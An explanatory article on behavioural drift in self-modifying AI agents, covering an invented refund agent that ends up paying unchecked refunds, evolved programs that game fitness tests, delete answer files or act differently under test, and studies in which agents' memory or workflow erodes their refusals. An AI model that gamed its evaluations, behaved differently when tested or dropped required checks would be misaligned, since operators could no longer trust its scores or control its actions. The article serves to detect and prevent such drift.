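# Behavioural drift in software and AI agents that modify themselves after deployment

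## How a program that changes itself comes to behave differently

A self-modifying system is a program or AI agent that makes lasting changes to its own code, instructions, memory, tools, workflow or model weights. Its operator usually welcomes the changes, because the system keeps the ones that appear to work and gets better at its job. But somebody tested and approved the system before it made them. Behavioural drift is an unauthorised difference in behaviour between that audited version and a descendant. A descendant is any later version produced from the audited one by one or more changes. A lineage is the chain of versions from the audited version to a descendant.

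Researchers have evolved programs inside computers for decades, but agents built on language models have made the subject practical. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, explains that a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so the model does not learn from the work it does. An agent that stores what worked is appealing because it can do better on later tasks. Much of the literature calls such agents "self-evolving".

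### Models and harnesses

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. Its weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine how it responds. On its own, a model can answer a question about refunds, but it cannot look up an order or pay anyone. For that it needs surrounding code, which engineers call the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as the model plus the harness. The harness builds the prompts, processes the model's answers, calls outside tools and tracks state. It repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is done.

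The word has older meanings, including the scripts that run a program through its tests. To separate the senses, de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, lists four things that an agent's harness must supply while the agent is working:

- a loop of reasoning, action and observation;
- an interface to tools;
- management of what enters and leaves the model's limited working text;
- control mechanisms, such as limits and verification, that do not rely on the model's obedience.

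The controls on an agent are part of its harness, so an agent that is allowed to edit the harness may also be allowed to edit them.

An agent can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their instructions, memory procedures and tools without changing the model. Developers like this approach because many of them rent a model through a vendor's interface and cannot alter its weights.

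Chen and colleagues count an agent as self-modifying if it writes, revises or selects stored material that later guides what it does. They exclude a system that only searches a fixed collection of documents, so keeping records is not enough by itself.

### The loop

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give the process a compact notation. They describe an agent by its changeable components:

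$$\theta = (\mathcal{M}, mem, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{W})$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the language model, $mem$ the memory, $\mathcal{T}$ the tools and $\mathcal{W}$ the workflow, meaning the order in which steps happen and who or what carries them out. The last three belong to the harness. After each task the agent moves to its next version:

$$\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i)$$

The subscript $i$ counts tasks, and $\theta_i$ is the set of components during task $i$. The trajectory $\tau_i$ records the situations the agent met and the actions it took, in alternating order. The feedback $r_i$ may come from outside, such as a customer's rating, or from the agent's critique of its own work. The evolution function $f$ is whatever procedure turns those three inputs into the next set of components. It may change one component, several or none. If an auditor approved $\theta_0$, then $\theta_{200}$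 is the result of up to 200 rounds of change since that version.

According to Shao and colleagues, the designer usually aims to find an $f$ that maximises the total utility $\sum_i u(\tau_i, r_i)$, where $u$ typically measures performance. This $u$ is the fitness measure, the score that decides which changes survive. It does not depend on $\theta_0$, the version that the auditor saw, so a descendant loses no points for how far it has moved from that version unless the designer adds a penalty.

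Chen and colleagues break $f$ into several steps. The agent acts, receives feedback, proposes a set of candidate updates, selects one or none of them, and commits the result. Selection depends on both an estimate of how useful a candidate is and the safety and authorisation evidence it needs before the agent adopts it. A system can easily have the usefulness estimate without the authorisation, because a candidate's success on its own task shows that it is useful there but does not authorise its use elsewhere.

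### Variation, inheritance and retention

When the loop runs many times, it becomes a process of selection in the biologist's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* lists variation, inheritance and reproduction among the conditions that writers have set for it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) quotes a similar list from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and stresses that selection requires no particular material, so it can happen in a computer as well as in DNA.

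A self-modifying agent meets the conditions for natural selection. Candidate updates differ from one another (variation), each new version carries over most of the current one, including its recent changes (inheritance), and changes are kept or discarded depending on how they score (differential retention). This process does not require a malicious designer or an agent that wants to change. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies the same reasoning to AI agents in general and predicts that those that are more accurate, cheaper or more self-preserving will spread.

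The variation need not be random either. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three mechanisms in a mathematical model. In the Darwinian one, individuals keep the behaviour they were born with, and better-adapted lineages grow faster. In the Lamarckian one, individuals also pass on what they have learned. In the agent-directed one, they generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best for further learning. When learning works well enough, each mechanism produces faster adaptation than the one before it. An agent that writes a lesson into its memory is at least Lamarckian, because its next version starts with that lesson.

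Adapting faster helps only if the evaluation is right. When Lo and Zhao give their agents a wrong target, generating more variants brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner, while the measured score keeps improving. The model shows that error can grow while the score rises, but it can't be used to predict how fast this would happen in a real agent, because its individuals choose between only two actions.

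Who or what does the selecting also matters. Lehman and colleagues compare one arrangement to horse breeding. A researcher writes a fitness function, such as the distance a simulated robot walks before it falls, and the computer breeds from the robots that score best. In the other arrangement, programs compete for processor time and storage without being scored, and those that last long enough to copy themselves persist. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry call these the "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios in a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*.

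An operator in the breeder's position can read the score, argue about it and change it. Nobody can do this when programs are selected by survival, as with computer viruses that alter themselves as they spread. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but doubt that regulators can apply it without measurable thresholds. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, continue a dispute with a critic about how near uncontrolled evolution of AI systems is. Operators are in the breeder's position with commercial agents that change themselves to earn higher ratings, such as the one in the example that follows.

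### An invented example: the refund agent

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-service agent that answers questions about orders and can pay refunds. In the audited version, refunds always begin with a customer's request, and a policy check runs in every conversation. The check approves a refund only if the records show that goods were lost or damaged and the total is $50 or less. It passes everything else to staff. As a second safeguard, the refund tool will not pay more than $50 on any order. Customers rate each conversation out of five. The agent may change its own memory, tools and workflow, and it keeps a change if ratings go up, or if conversations get shorter and ratings hold steady.

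In the first month, the agent stores a note in memory that customers with late parcels give better ratings when it offers a remedy before they ask. The note is accurate, and the policy check still blocks refunds for parcels that are merely late, so the agent offers apologies and new delivery dates.

In the second month, the program writes a new tool that refunds single items, because customers often find one broken cup in a box of four. The tool copies the $50 limit but applies it to each payment instead of each order. The policy check still adds up all the refunds in the conversation, so the old limit still holds.

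In the third month the agent changes its workflow so that the policy check runs only when a customer asks for a refund. Most customers write about addresses and delivery dates, and the check slows those conversations down for no benefit. The new workflow passes all of the shop's test conversations, but these date from the audited version, where every refund followed a request.

Then a customer writes to ask where a late parcel is. The agent follows its note and offers a refund. The customer had not asked for one, so no check runs. The item tool pays $45, $40 and $35 for the three things in the box, each payment under its limit. The parcel arrives two days later. The customer now has both the goods and $120, and leaves a five-star rating, which counts as evidence that the note was right.

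Nobody at the shop approved refunds for late parcels or $120 payments that no staff member sees. But a reviewer who compared any one of the changes with the audited version would have found nothing to object to. Together, the memory note and the narrower check are enough to produce unchecked refunds, and the item tool then removes the ceiling. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) calls this pattern "compositional drift", in which individually reasonable updates add up to a course of behaviour that nobody explicitly authorised.

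The example is invented, but the refunds are plausible. Shao and colleagues, who named this kind of harmful change "misevolution", describe a simulated service agent that came to associate refunds with high ratings after a customer rewarded it for granting an unreasonable refund.

### Telling drift from its lookalikes

Before looking for causes, an operator needs to know that behaviour has changed at all. *RADE* (2026) offers a simple statistic for two consecutive versions:

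$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a request drawn from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses for it: answer, decline, pass to a person, or authorise an action. $D$ is then the share of requests for which the two versions choose different types of outcome. A value above zero is not in itself a failure, since the new outcome may be better, but the operator can inspect the requests where the versions differ. $D$ does not include changes within the same type, so it would count a request for which the shop's agent used to give a delivery date and now authorises a refund, but not one for which the refund went from \$40 to \$120.

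Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a large cumulative change. If each of 50 updates changes the outcome on 1% of requests, the last version may differ from the audited one on as many as half of them. Testing whether an approval still holds therefore requires comparing the current version with the audited one.

Three other things can produce a change that looks much the same from outside.

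**The data changed.** If the shop starts selling furniture, an agent that never modifies itself may begin to give poor answers about assembly because the questions are new. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, where the inputs shift, from concept drift, where the right response to a given input shifts, as when the shop rewrites its returns policy. Either can make an unchanged system perform worse.

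**The vendor changed the model.** A vendor may update the model a customer uses without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title phrase for changes that the provider does not disclose. The terminology can mislead, because *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) calls this vendor-side change "behavioral drift". The customer did not cause the change, and reviewing the agent's own edits would not reveal it.

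**Somebody attacked the agent.** An attacker may hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads (prompt injection) or plant false entries in its memory (memory poisoning). Das and colleagues use the term "endogenous misalignment" only for failures that the updating process itself causes under realistic user feedback, without an attacker.

Behavioural drift and attacks can overlap more than their definitions suggest. Shao and colleagues' cases of misevolution include an agent that, while searching for improvements, installs a useful-looking tool from a public code repository. The tool contains a backdoor hidden there by an outsider. An operator who finds such a backdoor has both a security incident and a drift problem.

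Comparing an agent with a frozen copy of itself helps to identify why its behaviour changed. Das and colleagues pair each evolving agent with one that does not evolve and give both the same safety tasks. An operator can do the same by keeping a frozen copy of the audited version, provided both copies use the same vendor's model. If the frozen copy also fails, the agent's own changes cannot be the whole explanation, and the data or the vendor's model may be contributing. If only the evolving copy fails, the likely cause is something it has stored. One pair of runs is weak evidence, because the same agent can act differently on two attempts at the same task. For this reason, Das and colleagues also use a judge model to assess whether a failure can be traced to a particular update.

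### Why an approval attaches to a version

The shop's agent kept the same name through all three changes. The tests covered the behaviour of $\theta_0$, but by the end customers were dealing with $\theta_n$, which no one had tested.

Model names can mislead even in the simpler case where only the vendor makes changes. Abraham and Bucknall found that deepseek-chat, the identifier customers use to reach the Chinese company DeepSeek's model, stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. They distinguish a family identifier, which names a product line, from a snapshot identifier, which names one fixed artifact. If an evaluation gives only the family identifier, readers can't tell which system was tested. Of the nine model providers they examined, one named a pinned snapshot in its safety evaluation, and none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their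 requests was the one in the published report.

Hosting companies can make changes to a model detectable. Replicate, for example, labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code computed from the model's files. An evaluator who records the hash can later check that the hosted files are identical.

A model snapshot pins only $\mathcal{M}$, so a self-modifying agent needs a label that covers more. The refund agent could have run on the same model throughout, and a certificate naming that model would have remained accurate while the agent gave away $120 at a time. Tallam similarly argues that a compliance attestation issued at deployment gives little assurance if the agent can later silently change what its decisions rest on. To identify what the shop approved, the record has to pin the memory, tools and workflow as well as the model. A hash over all four would have changed on the day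 the agent stored its note about late parcels.

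## Checking what the fitness measure will reward

A hash shows that the refund agent has changed, but only after the change has happened. The operator chooses the fitness measure before the loop starts, and can work out from it which changes the loop will tend to keep. Four things commonly go wrong. A version may score well without doing the job. A harmful change may arrive in the same edit as a useful one. Behaviour that doesn't affect the score may change in any direction. Versions may also benefit from faults in the software around them.

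### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a population geneticist, published a formula for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it in this form:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

In a population of versions of an agent, the number $z$ describes a trait of each version, such as 1 if it skips a confirmation step and 0 if it does not. The average $\bar{z}$ is then the share of versions that skip the step, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in that share over one generation. A version's fitness $w$ is the number of descendants it leaves, and $\bar{w}$ is the average fitness. The trait can be anything, and *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) points out that it may raise fitness, lower it or leave it unchanged.

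The covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$ is the selection term. It is positive when versions with more of the trait leave more descendants, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when the two are unrelated. The transmission term, $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$, covers everything apart from selection, including rewrites that add or remove the trait. Here $\Delta z$ is the difference in the trait between a version and the average of its descendants, and $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over the population, with more weight given to versions that have more descendants.

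The derivation is short. Let $q_i$ be version $i$'s share of the population, and $q'_i$ the share of the next generation that descends from it, so that $q'_i = q_i w_i/\bar{w}$. If $z'_i$ is the average trait among those descendants, then

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \sum q'_i z'_i - \sum q_i z_i = \sum (q'_i - q_i)\,z_i + \sum q'_i\,(z'_i - z_i)$$

Substituting for $q'_i$ turns the first sum on the right into $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)/\bar{w}$ and the second into $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)/\bar{w}$.

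The equation follows from definitions, so it holds for every population, and critics have dismissed it as a tautology. Frank agrees that it is one but defends it as a way of separating selection from everything else. Using it to make predictions requires fitness values, which in a self-modifying system depend largely on the fitness measure.

### One percent of versions skip a step

Suppose a company runs a large population of payment agents that copy and modify themselves. In the audited version, the customer confirms the amount before any money moves. One percent of versions skip that step. Their conversations are shorter, so they score better and leave 1.2 times as many descendants per generation as the others. Every descendant confirms or skips as its parent did, so the transmission term is zero.

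In the first generation the average fitness is $0.01 \times 1.2 + 0.99 \times 1 = 1.002$, and the covariance is $0.2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.00198$. Dividing the second by the first gives a rise of about 0.2 percentage points, which few operators would notice. After $t$ generations the share is

$$p_t = \frac{0.01 \times 1.2^t}{0.01 \times 1.2^t + 0.99}$$

| Generation | Share of versions that skip confirmation |
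|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 20 | 28% |
| 30 | 71% |
| 40 | 94% |

The covariance equals $0.2\,p(1-p)$, which is largest when half the versions have the habit. Around that point, the habit's share rises by about 4.5 percentage points per generation. The habit reaches half the population in about 25 generations when its advantage is 1.2, but would need about 230 if the advantage were 1.02.

*A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) warns that the Price equation cannot simply be repeated over many generations, because it tracks averages and the next step depends on the whole distribution. The example avoids this problem because its trait is either present or absent, so the average fully describes the distribution. The example also assumes that the advantage stays at 1.2 and that the population is large, since in a small population the 1% could die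 out by chance.

The transmission term gives the amount of repair needed to stop the spread. If a process restores the confirmation step in a fraction $m$ of the descendants of versions that skip it, skipping can spread from a low level only while $1.2(1-m) > 1$, so restoring the step in one descendant out of six is enough to stop it. Changing the fitness measure so that it doesn't reward skipping also stops the spread, without any repairs.

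Many agents have no population of versions. The shop's refund agent has a single current version, and any modified version that scores higher replaces it at once. If skipping a step raised the score, the habit would go from 0% to 100% the first time the loop tried it. An operator of such an agent should therefore worry more about whether skipping a step raises the score than about how much.

### When the score differs from the goal

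GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution. It makes altered copies of the program, runs each copy against the user's tests and breeds from those that pass the most. Lehman and colleagues report that MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In another project, researchers limited the processor time each copy could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

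The researchers changed the fitness function or forbade particular behaviour, and eventually got working repairs. A sufficient test for the sorting program would also require the output to contain exactly the numbers that went in.

These accounts are first-hand, since the co-authors include GenProg researchers such as Westley Weimer and Stephanie Forrest. But Lehman and colleagues had asked their field for surprising stories, and they published 32 of the 90 submissions. A collection made this way can show that a failure happens and how it works, but not how often it happens, because nobody counted the runs that went as planned and nobody could submit a failure they hadn't noticed. Lehman and colleagues think the field's most common surprise is probably a mismatch between intended and actual selection, but this is an informed opinion.

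In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) at Massachusetts General Hospital measured a language-model system getting worse round by round. The system, Pythia, is a set of agents that rewrites its own prompt to find symptoms in medical notes. The researchers ran it with Llama 3.1 70B on 400 notes that clinicians had labelled. Pythia studied its mistakes on half of them, the development notes, to revise its prompt, and the researchers kept the other half for validation. Pythia began with only the name of a symptom and ran for seven rounds.

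The table gives F1 on the validation notes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a system finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

| Symptom | Share of notes with it | F1, round 1 | F1, round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Brain fog from Long COVID | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The share of true brain fog cases that Pythia found swung between none and all. In rounds 3 and 6 it found none, yet its accuracy was 95% to 97% because brain fog was absent from nearly all the notes. Cagan and colleagues conclude that the instability was worse for rarer symptoms. The swings fit that conclusion, but the losses in F1 do not. F1 fell 45% for shortness of breath, the most common symptom, but only 17% for chest pain. The brain fog figures also rest on only six patients (3% of 200 notes), so finding one more or one fewer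 changes the detection rate by 17 percentage points.

The group's plain-language account, Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), describes a system that raised its scores by becoming more cautious until it detected nothing, and calls accuracy the number that most systems optimise. According to the paper itself, however, Pythia worked towards two thresholds set by the user, one for missed cases and one for false alarms. It worked on whichever threshold it had not yet met, starting with missed cases if it had met neither, and returned to the previous prompt whenever F1 on the development notes fell. Optimising accuracy therefore did not cause the collapse, although an operator who watched only accuracy would have missed it. Returning to the previous prompt did not prevent the decline, probably because a prompt's score on the development notes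 was a poor guide to its performance on other notes.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was a guiding agent that steered Pythia in a new direction whenever results stopped improving. On brain fog, this produced the best development score, 0.47, but a validation score of zero. The second was a selector agent that let all seven rounds finish and then took the prompt with the highest development score. This avoided the collapse, and the researchers report that the selected prompt beat a list of expert keywords by 331% on brain fog. But the keyword list had flagged every note as positive, and the selector chose round 1 for all three symptoms, so the six later rounds added nothing to the selected prompts. The study supports keeping old versions, though it covers only one model and one hospital's notes.

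### Harmful changes that ride along

A positive covariance between a trait and fitness does not show that the trait causes high fitness. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) explains that the trait may produce high fitness, high fitness may produce the trait, or a third factor may produce both. If one edit contains a useful change and a harmful one, versions with the harmful change will leave more descendants because they also carry the useful one.

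Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in Aevol, a simulator in which digital organisms can secrete a molecule that helps their neighbours but lowers their own fitness. The researchers kept this penalty low until populations had evolved secretion, then raised it. Most populations quickly lost the secretion genes, but some kept them every time the researchers repeated the second stage. In those populations, the secretion genes often overlapped with genes needed for metabolism, so a mutation could hardly remove one without breaking the other.

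In the refund agent's third change, likewise, the condition that sped up questions about addresses also let unrequested refunds through. When an edit has separable parts, an operator can score each part alone and discard those that contribute nothing. That would not help here because the saving and the harm come from the same condition. The shop would have to lower a version's score directly for unchecked refunds.

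### Behaviour that the score ignores

If a trait has no effect on fitness, the covariance is zero and only the transmission term can change the average, but the change can still be large. Suppose a language model tidies the payment agents' instructions in every generation, and in doing so drops the confirmation step from 0.5% of the versions that still have it. If the model never restores the step, 18% of versions lack it after 40 generations, even though skipping it has no effect on fitness.

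Equal scores can also hide different methods. In Avida, a research platform, small programs copy themselves, mutate and run faster as a reward for performing calculations. One experiment rewarded them for determining whether two numbers were equal. Lehman and colleagues report that about half the populations evolved this ability, each in a different way, using between 17 and 43 instructions. Christoph Adami, one of Avida's creators, had rewarded programs for adding numbers. He told the journalist Zimmer (2005) that some of their methods were obvious, while others seemed insane.

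The method a system uses to score well starts to matter when conditions change. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two signal frequencies apart, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. His fitness measure did not reward circuits for working at other temperatures or on other chips.

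Some apparently neutral material does affect survival. Early researchers who evolved programs found that the programs filled up with junk code, which could be deleted without changing what the programs did. The junk made it less likely that a random change would hit something important, so programs with more of it had more intact offspring. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* reports a related result from Avida, where selection favoured groups of related programs with the highest average rate of copying. As Caltech explained when announcing the work, a slower program can displace a faster one if mutations harm it less. An agent that often rewrites itself might likewise accumulate parts that are hard to change, whatever they contribute to its score.

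### Faults in the surrounding software

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake aircraft smoothly as they landed on a carrier. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately. The aim and the scoring formula were reasonable, but these solutions relied on an error in the simulator's arithmetic. They applied forces too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero and was scored as a landing with no stress on the aircraft or pilot.

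In one GenProg experiment, the fitness function compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files that candidates were allowed to delete. One candidate deleted the files when it ran. With no answers to compare against, the test gave every candidate a perfect score. Storing the answers where candidates could not write and counting a missing answer as a failure would have prevented this. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, has since produced a comparable case of tampering.

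When programs are selected by survival, there is no score to correct. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a virtual computer in which programs compete for memory and processor time. Its memory held 60,000 instructions, and Ray started it with one 80-instruction program that only copied itself. The system flipped bits at random, mostly during copying. When memory was about 80% full, it began to delete programs, generally the oldest and those that made the most errors. Programs could read and run each other's code but could not overwrite each other's memory.

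The first parasites arose when a single flipped bit changed the marker at the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. A program with this mutation measured its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so it produced offspring without a copying routine. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but when one called for a copying routine, the system searched nearby memory, found a neighbour's and ran that. In runs that favoured small programs, the parasites had an advantage over their hosts until hosts became scarce.

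Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Some hosts evolved resistance, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved a way past it. Other programs took over a parasite's processor and made it copy them instead. Ray wanted open-ended evolution, so he had no reason to remove the permission that parasites depended on. As a precaution, he confined the programs to a virtual computer, so the real machine handled them only as data. An operator who did not want parasites would have to stop programs from running each other's code.

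Adding a score does not necessarily give the operator control. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) filled a simulation with 524,288 random 32-byte programs, divided them into 32 groups and gave each group a polynomial to calculate. A program that got three sample answers right was certain to interact with another program, while one that failed had a 30% chance. In each interaction, the computer joined the two programs end to end, ran the result and split it again. The researchers supplied no copying function, so a program spread only if its code happened to overwrite its partner.

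Programs that could copy themselves emerged, but the earliest kind used all 32 bytes for copying and had no room for calculation. As it spread, the number of solved tasks fell. The number recovered only when a more compact copier took over and left room for calculation. In a comparison run, Cicala and colleagues did the copying themselves, and the population solved more of the harder tasks. This favours not letting versions copy themselves if the operator wants the score to determine which ones spread.

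### Versions that act differently under test

Charles Ofria, another of Avida's creators, wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand mutation without them also evolving to copy themselves faster. He set Avida to pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates held steady at first and then began to rise.

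Lehman and colleagues, including Ofria, explain that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed as harmless and then copied quickly in the main population. Ofria changed the test to draw its inputs at random from the same distribution as normal operation. That helped, but programs then evolved to perform the rewarded calculations only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still copy faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the main population and deleting any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

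The primordial soup study produced a similar split without anyone trying to suppress a trait. In some runs Cicala and colleagues charged programs for running time during the test. If $k$ is the average number of steps a successful program used and $C$ sets the size of the charge, its chance of interacting was

$$p = 1 - C\,\frac{k}{512}$$

Programs responded by halting as soon as they had an answer. In a minority of runs, they halted only during the test. They could do this because the computer put the test question in a memory register that was nonzero for 15 of the 16 possible questions but always zero in real interactions. Some lineages used the same difference to skip their copying code during the test and run it afterwards. Conditional halting correlated modestly with a higher charge (rank correlation 0.21 across 800 runs).

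These programs are far too small to understand what a test is. Selection needed only a detectable difference between testing and use, and a reward for responding to it. An agent built on a language model receives much richer information about its situation, and invented customers and round-number orders in an evaluation could give it many cues that it is being tested.

### Questions to ask of any fitness measure

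Before switching on a loop like the refund agent's, the operator can ask:

- **What would a deliberately bad version score?** The shop could write one that gives every customer $50 and another that apologises and ends the conversation. If either beats the audited version, the measure needs work.
- **Which required steps lower the score?** The operator can remove them from the audited version one at a time, in a sandbox. Wherever the score rises, selection will favour versions without that step.
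- **Which required steps leave the score unchanged?** Selection will not preserve these, so each needs a pass-or-fail check of its own.
- **Can the useful part of a change be scored without the rest?** If not, the measure has to count the harm separately.
- **How many rare but serious cases does the evaluation contain?** With six fraudulent claims in the set, luck may pick the winner. Even a large set only samples what customers will do.
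- **Do the same cases both choose the winner and supply its reported score?** A version chosen on one set of conversations needs a score from another.
- **What can a candidate read, change or run during scoring?** Ratings, expected answers and other versions' files should be beyond its reach.
- **How could a version tell a test from real work?** Fixed inputs are the obvious cue, but customer names, dates and missing payment records may also serve.
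- **What else keeps a version running?** If versions can copy themselves or start new processes, some may persist whatever they score.

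## Listing what the system can change, and what each change has done

A fitness measure can only reward changes the system can make, so before the loop starts, the operator also needs a list of everything the system can write to.

File permissions, database accounts and deployment credentials are better sources for this list than design documents, because they show what the agent can change in practice rather than what the engineers meant it to change. For each part, the operator notes who or what can write to it, whether the system keeps old versions, whether staff can restore them, and which other services use it. People can also affect a part indirectly. For example, a customer has no access to the refund agent's memory, but the customer's rating of the agent influences what goes into it.

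The model, memory, tools and workflow are a good start to a list of what the system can change. In a paper released in September 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Shao and colleagues measured what happened when agents changed each of them. In most of their experiments, they took an existing self-improving system, let it improve at ordinary work, and compared its safety before and after.

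Three of the experiments used RedCode-Gen, a test made up of 160 requests for malicious code. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 (a clear refusal) to 10 (fully malicious code that meets the request). The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that an agent declines. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, that achieve their harmful result.

| Part that changed | Score on ordinary work | Refusal rate on RedCode-Gen |
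|---|---|---|
| Memory (SE-Agent) | 46.0% → 60.0% of software problems solved | 99.4% → 54.4% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | 81.6% → 93.3% on programming tasks | 36.3% → 5.6% |
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7B coding model) | 54.0% → 72.6% on maths problems | 31.3% → 0.6% |

In every row, an operator who watched only the score on ordinary work would have seen an improvement.

### Memory

SE-Agent is a coding agent that summarises strategies from its past attempts and reads the summaries when it starts a new task. Shao and colleagues ran it with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on 50 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, then gave it the RedCode-Gen requests together with its accumulated notes. Its refusal rate fell, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Another 25% of its responses after the three rounds were neither refusals nor successful attacks. These were probably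 irrelevant or incomplete code, which the scoring scale gives middle grades.

The notes came from ordinary software work, and the model's weights stayed the same. But the prompt also changed in other ways. The original prompt described the agent only as a helpful coding assistant. The new one was much longer and encouraged the agent to use strategies from earlier successes to complete the current task. Either difference might weaken refusals, whatever the notes contained.

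In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a memory built entirely from harmless tasks, then tested them on three sets of harmful tasks covering web browsing and simulated households. The attack success rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and test. On BrowserART, a test for browsing agents, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

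The researchers then repeated the comparison with agents that kept adding to their memory as they worked. GPT-4o reached 51% on BrowserART with its memories, and 38% when the researchers replaced them with extra system instructions of the same length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 22% with memories and stayed at 17% with the extra instructions. The content of the memories, rather than their length, therefore explains most of the rise.

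Zhao and colleagues also examined cases in which a memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the memory supplied steps for completing a task. Some steps were generic, such as opening a container and putting something in it. Others, such as lighting a flame, were harmless where the agent learned them but dangerous elsewhere. In a minority of cases, including 39% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's in the household test, the memory mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, so the agent could complete a harmful task that it had previously failed at. Some of the safety that agents lose with experience therefore came from failed attempts at harmful tasks rather than from caution.

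Retrieving more memories for each task made GPT-4o less safe, even though every memory was harmless on its own. An operator should therefore list the retrieval settings as a changeable part, separately from the stored memories.

The two studies differ on timing. In the household test, Zhao and colleagues found that attack success rose early and never returned to its starting level. Shao and colleagues followed their simulated service agent, the one that learned to associate refunds with high ratings, for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-72B and used the memory system of the AgentNet agent framework. Its safety held steady until round 60 and then suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, the refund from which it learned the association came between rounds 50 and 60. With one agent and ten queries, the experiment can show that such a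 collapse is possible but not how common it is.

To test more models, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case included three past successes and three past failures, chosen to make a bad action look successful. None of the seven models did anything unsafe without these histories. When the histories were included, in one run, the judge marked 14 of GPT-5's 40 responses and 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's as unsafe. One agent answered a question about the exchange policy by issuing a refund. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a medical assistant, reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

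Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and one of the models tested, but human judges disagreed with it on at most two of the 40 cases for any model. The experiment's weakness is that the researchers wrote the misleading histories themselves, so the figures measure how models respond to a biased memory, but not how often an agent would acquire one.

Memory may also make agents more likely to invent results. On 30 tasks with deliberately broken tools, GPT-4.1 made up an answer 60% of the time without a memory of past plans and 70% of the time with one. The difference is three tasks, so it may be due to chance.

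### Workflow

AFlow searches for better ways to arrange the steps of a task. Shao and colleagues started it with a single step that wrote an answer, ran it for 20 rounds on programming problems with Qwen2.5-72B, and kept the highest-scoring workflow. That workflow wrote three answers independently and used an "ensemble" step to choose among them. Nothing in it mentions safety or removes a check, yet the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

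The researchers traced the change to the ensemble step, which tended to select more detailed answers. In one case it rejected a harmless simulation that only printed text and selected a program that contacted an attacker's server.

For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose each of the three attempts refuses with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the ensemble step picks a refusal only when all three refuse. The workflow would then refuse $0.363^3$ of the requests, or about 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the match is partly luck. Still, a step that chooses the fullest of several answers can remove most refusals without making any single attempt less cautious.

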